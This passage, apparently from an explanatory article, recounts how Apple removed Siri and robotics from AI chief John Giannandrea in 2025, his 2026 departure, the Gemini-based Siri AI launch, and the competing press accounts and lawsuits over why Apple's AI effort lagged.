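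Gurman places the meeting "around early 2025", in a conference room near Federighi's software engineering department. Cook was absent, and Jeff Williams, then the chief operating officer, opened the meeting. The others there included the senior vice presidents, the chief financial officer, the design chief Alan Dye, and Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset, according to PhoneArena. Giannandrea also attended.

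Apple Intelligence had flopped, in Gurman's words, and the Siri overhaul was about to be delayed. The executives had to decide what to recommend to Cook. Federighi did most of the talking, and Rockwell volunteered to fix Siri. About ten years earlier, Dan Riccio, then the head of hardware, had asked Rockwell for a five-year plan to rework Siri, but Apple's leaders had shown little interest. Giannandrea, Apple's AI chief, was present when the group concluded that the company had a leadership problem in AI.

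Rockwell thought the new job would make him head of all AI in Giannandrea's place, reporting to Cook, while Federighi wanted him to run only Siri, inside the software group. Rockwell felt that Federighi had been slow to take AI seriously, and he wanted to become a senior vice president, so for a while he backed away from the job. Cook was close to approving the plan in March, around the time of a retreat for Apple's top 100 leaders, and Rockwell eventually accepted Federighi's version. According to AppleInsider's retelling, Cook, who normally left product plans to his deputies, also began to make decisions about AI himself.

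### Losing Siri and robotics

Apple told its staff about the change on 20 March 2025. Rockwell left the Vision Pro group to run Siri and reported to Federighi, whose part of the company had run Siri until it moved to Giannandrea in 2018.

The best-known explanation for the move comes from Bloomberg, which reported the same day that Cook had "lost confidence" in Giannandrea's ability to "execute on product development". Nusca and many others repeated it. Apple has never said this publicly, and Bloomberg did not name its sources. The transfer itself is better established, since Apple announced it internally and Cook later credited Federighi with overseeing the Siri work.

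The next month, on 24 April, Bloomberg reported that Apple would also move its robotics unit from Giannandrea's organisation to the hardware division under John Ternus. The account of this transfer also relies on unnamed sources. The unit was small and secretive, and its projects reportedly included a tabletop device with a screen on a robotic arm. Some later summaries combine the two transfers. MacRumors' *Apple's AI Chief John Giannandrea Departs This Week*, for example, says he lost Siri, robotics and other AI teams in March 2025.

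Giannandrea kept his title, his place on the executive team and the groups that built Apple's AI models, but he no longer ran Siri, the product that most relied on those models.

### Retirement and departure

Apple announced on 1 December 2025 that Giannandrea was stepping down, would stay on as an adviser, and would retire in the spring of 2026. The release is the fullest official account of what he still ran at the end. Apple listed four areas:

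- Apple Foundation Models, the large models behind Apple Intelligence
- Search and Knowledge
- machine-learning research
- AI infrastructure

Siri and Core ML, which Apple had put at the centre of his job in 2018, were not on the list.

Amar Subramanya, whom Apple had just hired as vice president of AI, took over Foundation Models, research, and AI Safety and Evaluation, which tests models for harmful or poor results. He came from Microsoft, where he had briefly been a corporate vice president of AI. Before that, he spent 16 years at Google, where he had been head of engineering for the assistant built on Gemini, Google's family of large language models.

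The rest of Giannandrea's organisation went to Sabih Khan, who had succeeded Williams as chief operating officer, and Eddy Cue, the head of services. Apple said this would bring the teams closer to similar ones, but did not say which teams went to which executive. Search and Knowledge fits most naturally with Cue's online services, and infrastructure with Khan's operations.

Apple has not filled Giannandrea's post, although Rockwell had hoped for a single head of AI who would report to Cook. Giannandrea had reported to Cook, but Subramanya is a vice president, one rank lower, and reports to Federighi, the software chief. Rockwell also reports to Federighi, who now oversees both Siri and the models it runs on.

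Cook thanked Giannandrea for "building and advancing our AI work", and the release contained no criticism of him. Its only reference to the delay was Cook's statement that a more personalized Siri would reach users "next year". Bloomberg's *Apple AI Head John Giannandrea to Leave After Chaotic Stint* (2025) called his tenure tumultuous and Apple's entry into generative AI "fumbled".

He spent the following months as an adviser. Gurman called this "resting and vesting", Silicon Valley slang for staying on the payroll until granted shares become the employee's to keep. Apple's next vesting date was 15 April 2026, and Gurman reported that Giannandrea would leave that week, after eight years at the company. Apple had said only that he would leave in "the spring".

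Gurman thought Giannandrea was unlikely to join another big technology company and expected him to take seats on corporate boards and advise start-ups, MacRumors reported. Giannandrea does not appear to have announced a new post since.

### The Siri that shipped in 2026

Apple finished the upgrade with Google's help. In January 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple Foundation Models on Google's Gemini models. Rockwell, Federighi and Cue made the deal, according to AppleInsider's account of Gurman's reporting. By then Giannandrea was an adviser.

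At WWDC on 8 June 2026, about two months after his reported departure, Apple (2026) introduced "Siri AI", which it called an entirely new version of the assistant. It has the three abilities that Apple had promised in 2024. It can find personal information, such as a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. It can also answer questions about what is on the screen and act across apps, for instance by adding a recipe to Notes after a conversation about what to bring to a potluck. Siri AI also answers general questions from the web and has its own app, where people can return to earlier conversations, as in ChatGPT.

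Apple openly acknowledged Google's part, saying in a release that it had built its new models "in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models" (Apple, 2026). The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* reported that Apple's announcement did not name Google, which is true of a separate release about Siri AI published the same day. The models run partly on the device and partly on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers, which process requests without storing the personal data in them. The press has reported that Siri AI uses a custom Gemini model with about 1.2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), but Apple did not confirm this in either release.

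The reception in June was mixed. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had moved on to agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Federighi told reporters that it was "very early days" for such tools. Ray Wang, an analyst at Constellation Research, thought that consumers would not mind the wait if Apple protected their privacy, but that software developers would mind it.

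Apple released Siri AI to the public on 14 September 2026, as Holt (2026) reported in *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate*. That was 27 months after Apple first demonstrated personalized Siri and 18 months after it announced the delay. The release was a beta, at first only in English. On phones it needs an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, and users had to join a waitlist, according to MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026). By early November Apple was using the waitlist only when demand was high. AppleInsider's *Siri AI waitlist is (mostly) a thing of the past* (2026) describes a test on 6 November with immediate access.

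French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish followed on 26 October. *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a notice in which Apple promised four more languages, including Turkish and Vietnamese, by the end of the year.

People in the European Union can use Siri AI on a Mac or a Vision Pro, but they could not use it on an iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch when Apple published *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open their systems to competitors. In the notice, which gives its side of a continuing dispute, Apple said regulators had rejected every proposal it made for launching Siri AI while safely supporting rival assistants. In China, Apple held back Siri AI and the other new Apple Intelligence features while it sought regulatory approval, and the matter was still unresolved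 when iOS 27 came out.

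## Why Apple fell behind in AI: the competing explanations

Most of what the public knows about Apple's struggles with AI comes from three investigations in the spring of 2025. Wayne Ma published the first in The Information on 10 April, three weeks after Apple took Siri away from Giannandrea. Tripp Mickle followed in The New York Times the next day, and Mark Gurman and Drake Bennett in Bloomberg on 18 May.

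The reports agree on many of the events but support two explanations. One is that Giannandrea ran his group badly and misjudged large language models. The other is that Apple hired a prominent AI chief and then withheld the money and authority he needed.

### The case against Giannandrea

Giannandrea ran Siri for almost seven years, yet it improved only in small ways. More than half a dozen former members of his group told Ma that poor leadership was to blame, according to 9to5Mac's *This is how Apple’s big Siri shake-up happened, per report*. Since they came from his own group, rivalry between departments does not easily explain their criticism. Engineers at Apple nicknamed the group, officially AI/ML, "AIMLess".

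The former staff singled out Robby Walker, who had run Siri under Giannandrea since 2022, as lacking ambition. MacRumors lists some of Ma's examples. Walker concentrated on "small wins", such as making Siri respond faster. One of his favourite projects, letting people say "Siri" instead of "Hey Siri", took more than two years. He also rejected engineers' proposal to use large language models to recognise when a user was in distress. Apple dropped most of the voice controls it had planned for the Vision Pro, such as resizing windows, because the Siri team could not build them.

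Giannandrea's own plan for Siri was also gradual. He thought the right training data and better collection of answers from the web would fix it. Ma's report calls this his "hill-climbing" philosophy. In computing, hill climbing means making a small change, keeping it if a score improves, and repeating. It works well on a system with a sound design, but it can stop where no small change helps, even when a much better design is possible. Engineers may have to accept worse results at first to switch to that design.

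ChatGPT's release suggested that a better approach to AI was possible, but Giannandrea told employees afterward that he did not believe such chatbots added much value for users. Former staff recalled little urgency among the group's leaders.

Federighi had assembled hundreds of machine-learning engineers in his own software organisation. His deputy Sebastien Marineau-Mes ran this team, Intelligent Systems, which built many of the Apple Intelligence features that Apple did release. It worked under the same finance chief and privacy rules as Giannandrea's group, so those constraints cannot be the whole explanation. However, the Siri team had to build software that could find a flight in someone's email and act on it, which is much harder than summarising a notification.

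People elsewhere at Apple also thought Giannandrea was too relaxed a manager. "They just don't execute," one executive told Bloomberg of his team, saying that, unlike every other engineering team, it did not push hard to finish on time.

### The case against Apple

Siri was already in trouble when Giannandrea arrived. The National Pension Service, the South Korean pension fund leading a shareholder lawsuit against Apple, says in its *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) that Apple released Siri before it was fully ready and that staff had argued ever since about whether to patch it or start again. Former employees told Ma that Siri had been a "hot potato" that Apple passed between teams, including Cue's and Federighi's, without much improvement.

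Giannandrea also depended on Federighi, who controlled the operating systems that any new Siri had to work within. Several of Federighi's colleagues told Bloomberg that he did not see AI as a core capability of phones or computers and did not want to divert resources from Apple's yearly software updates. He changed his mind after trying ChatGPT on a personal project. He then demanded as many AI features as possible for the 2024 iPhone software, which left the engineers less than two years to build them.

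Apple's rules made AI development harder. Its privacy policy kept engineers from examining users' data, so they had less material for training models and could not easily check whether features worked on people's devices. In 2023 managers also told engineers they could use other companies' models only for comparison, not in finished products, even though Apple's own models performed much worse than OpenAI's. Ma's report does not establish who imposed this ban. Federighi relaxed it after he took over Siri, allowing engineers to use open-source models from outside Apple.

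The technology writer M.G. Siegler draws on Gurman's reporting in *There's No Free Lunch at Apple* to argue that Apple has trouble absorbing leaders from outside. Giannandrea reported to Cook, but in Siegler's view he lacked the influence of executives who had worked closely with Steve Jobs. This would explain how Apple's AI chief could lose arguments about AI to colleagues in finance and software.

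This explanation fits several of the reported decisions, but Rockwell's career complicates it. He joined Apple in 2015, only three years before Giannandrea, and Bloomberg reported that his early proposals for Siri led to little beyond better voices. Apple put him in charge of Siri after he had launched the Vision Pro, so an outsider could evidently gain influence by shipping a product.

### How the new Siri failed

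The Siri team had trouble settling on a design. Ma reports that it first considered two language models, which it called Mini Mouse and Mighty Mouse. Mini Mouse would run on the phone and handle simple requests such as setting an alarm, while Mighty Mouse would run in a data centre and handle harder ones, such as booking an Uber to the user's next meeting. The split would keep simple requests quick and private, but Siri would need a reliable way to decide where to send each request.

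Siri's leaders then chose to build a single large model for everything. That would avoid having to choose between models, but the single model would have to run in the cloud. Apple had spent years moving most of Siri's software onto the device for privacy, and this plan would have reversed that work. More changes of direction followed, and some frustrated engineers left.

Apple eventually tried to add the new abilities to the old Siri. Engineers split the system in half, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Why Apple Still Hasn't Cracked AI* (Tsai, 2025). They kept the old code for established features such as alarms and wrote new code for requests that used personal data. Apple considered this the fastest way to release the new features.

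Individual features often looked good when engineers tested them separately, but problems appeared when they merged the code and tested the pieces together in Siri. Bloomberg's sources did not describe the specific faults. Such a design could fail on a request like "Wake me two hours before my mother's flight lands." The new code has to find the flight in an email and work out the landing time, and the old code has to set the alarm. If Siri treats the request as an ordinary alarm, it never looks for the flight. If it finds the flight but passes on the time in a form the old code cannot use, the user may get no alarm even though both halves work correctly.

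Apple aimed to release the features in April 2025. A few weeks earlier, Federighi installed a test version on his own phone and was shocked to find that many did not work. One of the failures was a voice request for his driver's licence number.

The reported figures suggest that Siri was far from ready. According to MacRumors (2025), Mickle found that it was inaccurate on nearly a third of requests in internal tests. Bloomberg reported that Walker told his staff in March that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80 per cent of the time. Mickle's figure roughly matches the lower end of Walker's range, but neither account explains which requests Apple tested or what counted as a success.

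Even the higher figure, 80 per cent, is poor for an assistant. The manager in Apple's 2024 demonstration asked three questions in a row. If each answer independently had a two-thirds chance of being right, all three would be right about 30 per cent of the time. With an 80 per cent chance, that rises to about 51 per cent. An assistant that acts across apps can also do more damage than one that only answers questions, for example by sending a message to the wrong person.

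This is the strongest evidence against Giannandrea, because his organisation was responsible for Siri throughout these changes. Federighi is partly to blame for the rush. Apple in effect gave up on the split. Bloomberg later reported that Apple's engineers in Zurich were working on a Siri built around a single language model, and in August 2025 Federighi told staff that an "end-to-end revamp" had produced the results Apple needed.

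### Who controlled the chip budget

Giannandrea asked Cook for more AI chips in early 2023. Apple's data centres then had about 50,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use to train large models, and these chips were more than five years old. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were buying hundreds of thousands of newer ones. According to Mickle's account, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Tim Cook approved big AI investment in 2023*, Cook approved doubling the team's chip budget, but Luca Maestri, then the chief financial officer, cut the increase to less than half of what Cook had approved and encouraged the team to make its existing chips more efficient.

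Other reports misstate the size of the cut. Laptop Mag's *Inside Apple's AI struggles* says Maestri cut the budget itself to less than half, and the pension fund's lawyers write that he halved the number of new chips. In Mickle's account, the budget still grew. If the budget had started at $100 million, Cook would have approved $200 million and Maestri would have allowed less than $150 million.

Giannandrea's team had to negotiate for computing power from Google and Amazon, and did some of its development on Google-designed chips. The pension fund's lawyers call these chips lower in quality, but Google trains its own Gemini models on chips of this kind. An Apple spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company had fulfilled Giannandrea's request over time. If so, the dispute is about how long he had to wait. A delay in 2023 mattered because Apple planned to release its first generative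 features in 2024.

Siegler points out in *Failure Has Many Fathers at Apple Right Now* that Cook, who had approved the larger budget, could have overruled his finance chief. The cut therefore supports the view that Giannandrea lacked backing. More chips would have helped his team train better models and might have closed some of the gap with OpenAI, but they would not have made the two halves of Siri work together. Even twice as many GPUs would have left Apple far behind its largest rivals.

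### Who made the promise in June 2024

The Siri delay was harder on Apple because it had already shown the features to the public. Ma's sources said the WWDC demonstration surprised members of the Siri team because they had never seen working versions of the features. According to one former employee, the only new part that worked on test devices was a coloured ribbon pulsing around the edge of the screen. Until then, Apple had normally shown a feature only after it ran on test devices and marketing staff had checked that its release date was realistic.

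Accounts differ on whether the demonstration was fake. According to MacRumors, Ma reported that it was effectively fictitious. iClarified's *Why Apple Still Can't Catch Up in AI* (2025) says Bloomberg found that Apple had shown videos of early prototypes. Federighi and Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, insisted in interviews in June 2025 that the software in the video was real. A prototype that handled a few rehearsed questions would fit most of these accounts. Engineers who never saw it could honestly say they knew of no working version, and it would still have been a weak basis for promising a product within a year.

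Giannandrea told colleagues that much of the blame belonged to the marketing and advertising teams, which had promoted unfinished features. Gurman, discussing his investigation on the Bloomberg podcast *Did Apple Sleep Through the AI Revolution?* (2025), likewise described a "complete disconnect" between engineering and marketing. But Kelsey Peterson, who demonstrated the new Siri, was senior director of AI and machine learning and apparently worked in Giannandrea's own organisation. Giannandrea also appeared on stage with Federighi at John Gruber's live talk show after the conference.

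Nobody has reported who approved the demonstration or whether Giannandrea objected beforehand. He was the executive best placed to know how little of Siri worked. Unless he warned his colleagues, he shares responsibility for the promise with Cook, Federighi and the marketing department.

### Whether an earlier start would have helped

Giannandrea underestimated chatbots. In May 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, Bloomberg reported that he still did not think consumers wanted them. But he asked Cook for the extra chips only a few months after that release, so he had evidently seen that Apple needed larger models. Personalized Siri was also not a chatbot, and was closer to the language-understanding software he had wanted at Google.

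An earlier start would probably have helped Apple keep and recruit researchers. Three engineers who had worked on its search technology left for Google in 2023, partly because they expected better opportunities to work on large language models. Cook personally tried to persuade them to stay. Apple would also have had more time to train its models before Federighi rushed to fill its 2024 software with AI.

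Amazon's experience suggests that urgency would not have been enough. Amazon was buying far more chips than Apple and previewed a version of its Alexa assistant based on a language model in September 2023, but it did not begin releasing that version until early 2025. Like Apple, it had millions of people using an older assistant for timers and music, and could not switch that assistant off while it built a new one. OpenAI had no such product to protect. Some of Apple's delay therefore came from a problem that a more enthusiastic AI chief would also have faced.

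Apple could have relied on outside models sooner, and Giannandrea's judgement looks better on this question. In 2024 Apple arranged for Siri to pass some questions to ChatGPT. According to Tsai's summary of Bloomberg's report, Giannandrea preferred Google's Gemini because he worried about how OpenAI handled privacy, but Apple's corporate development team, which negotiates such deals, prevailed. He had come from Google, so he knew its technology well and may have been partial to it.

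Apple's decision in 2026 to base its own models on Gemini partly supports Giannandrea's choice of supplier. AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint in a court filing that the ChatGPT feature had badly underperformed. OpenAI had an interest in playing down the deal, because it was defending itself against a claim that the deal harmed competition. Giannandrea's proposal was more modest than what Apple eventually did. In 2024 Gemini would have answered questions that Siri could not, but Apple's own models would still have had to search the user's messages and act across apps, so choosing Google would not have fixed the features that Apple delayed.

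### Unnamed sources and the lawsuits

Nearly all the damaging details come from anonymous sources. heise online's *Apple's CFO allegedly blocked the procurement of GPUs* notes that Mickle relied on five people familiar with the chip decision. Gurman spoke to several employees and people close to Apple, some of whom spoke anonymously, and Apple declined to comment on his story. The three investigations overlap, but readers cannot tell whether they share sources.

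Many of the sources may have had a stake in the outcome. By early 2025, Giannandrea's and Federighi's groups distrusted each other so much that one of Giannandrea's deputies asked engineers to document a joint project in detail, so that Federighi's group could not blame the AI team if the project failed. In *The Unsolved Puzzle of Apple Computer's "AI" Misadventures Over the Past Year*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) could not tell whether the source of Bloomberg's story about Federighi testing Siri on his phone was trying to help Federighi or hurt him. The story makes Federighi look like the person who discovered the problem, but also like a software chief who did so only weeks before the planned release.

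Apple's executives have said little on the record. Federighi said at WWDC in June 2025 that the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar" (Fortune, 2025). He did not explain who had misjudged the time. Giannandrea does not appear to have given his own account in public.

Lawsuits do not seem to have produced any sworn testimony so far about why Siri was late. Peter Landsheft filed the first of the iPhone buyers' suits in March 2025, and seven related actions followed, according to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*. MacDailyNews' *$250 million Siri delay settlement approved* (2026) reports that Apple settled before a trial and that a judge gave the agreement preliminary approval in July 2026.

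Elon Musk's companies X Corp and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over the ChatGPT arrangement. According to AppleInsider, the court agreed that Apple should search Federighi's files for evidence because he had probably been a key decision-maker. The search might have clarified why Apple chose OpenAI over Google. But *Musk Drops Apple Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Siri Deal, Keeps Suing OpenAI* (MacRumors, 2026) reported that Musk's companies asked to drop their claims against Apple on 14 September 2026, while continuing to sue OpenAI.

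The National Pension Service's shareholder suit is the most directly relevant to the dispute. Its defendants include Cook, Maestri, Federighi and Peterson, but not Giannandrea. His absence does not clear him, because the suit concerns what Apple told investors, not who mismanaged Siri. The fund's lawyers allege that Apple barely had a working prototype when it advertised the new Siri. They rely partly on unnamed former employees and repeat much of the 2025 press coverage, so their account of the chip dispute does not confirm Mickle's.

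Apple asked the court to dismiss the case in February 2026. According to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026), it argued that the fund had made a "massive and unsupported leap" in blaming fraud for temporary falls in the share price. Federal law normally prevents shareholders from demanding documents and testimony while a motion to dismiss is pending. The court paused the case on 17 July to wait for a Supreme Court ruling in a separate dispute over the App Store, according to Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check, the fund's law firm. The next conference is scheduled for 2 February 2027.
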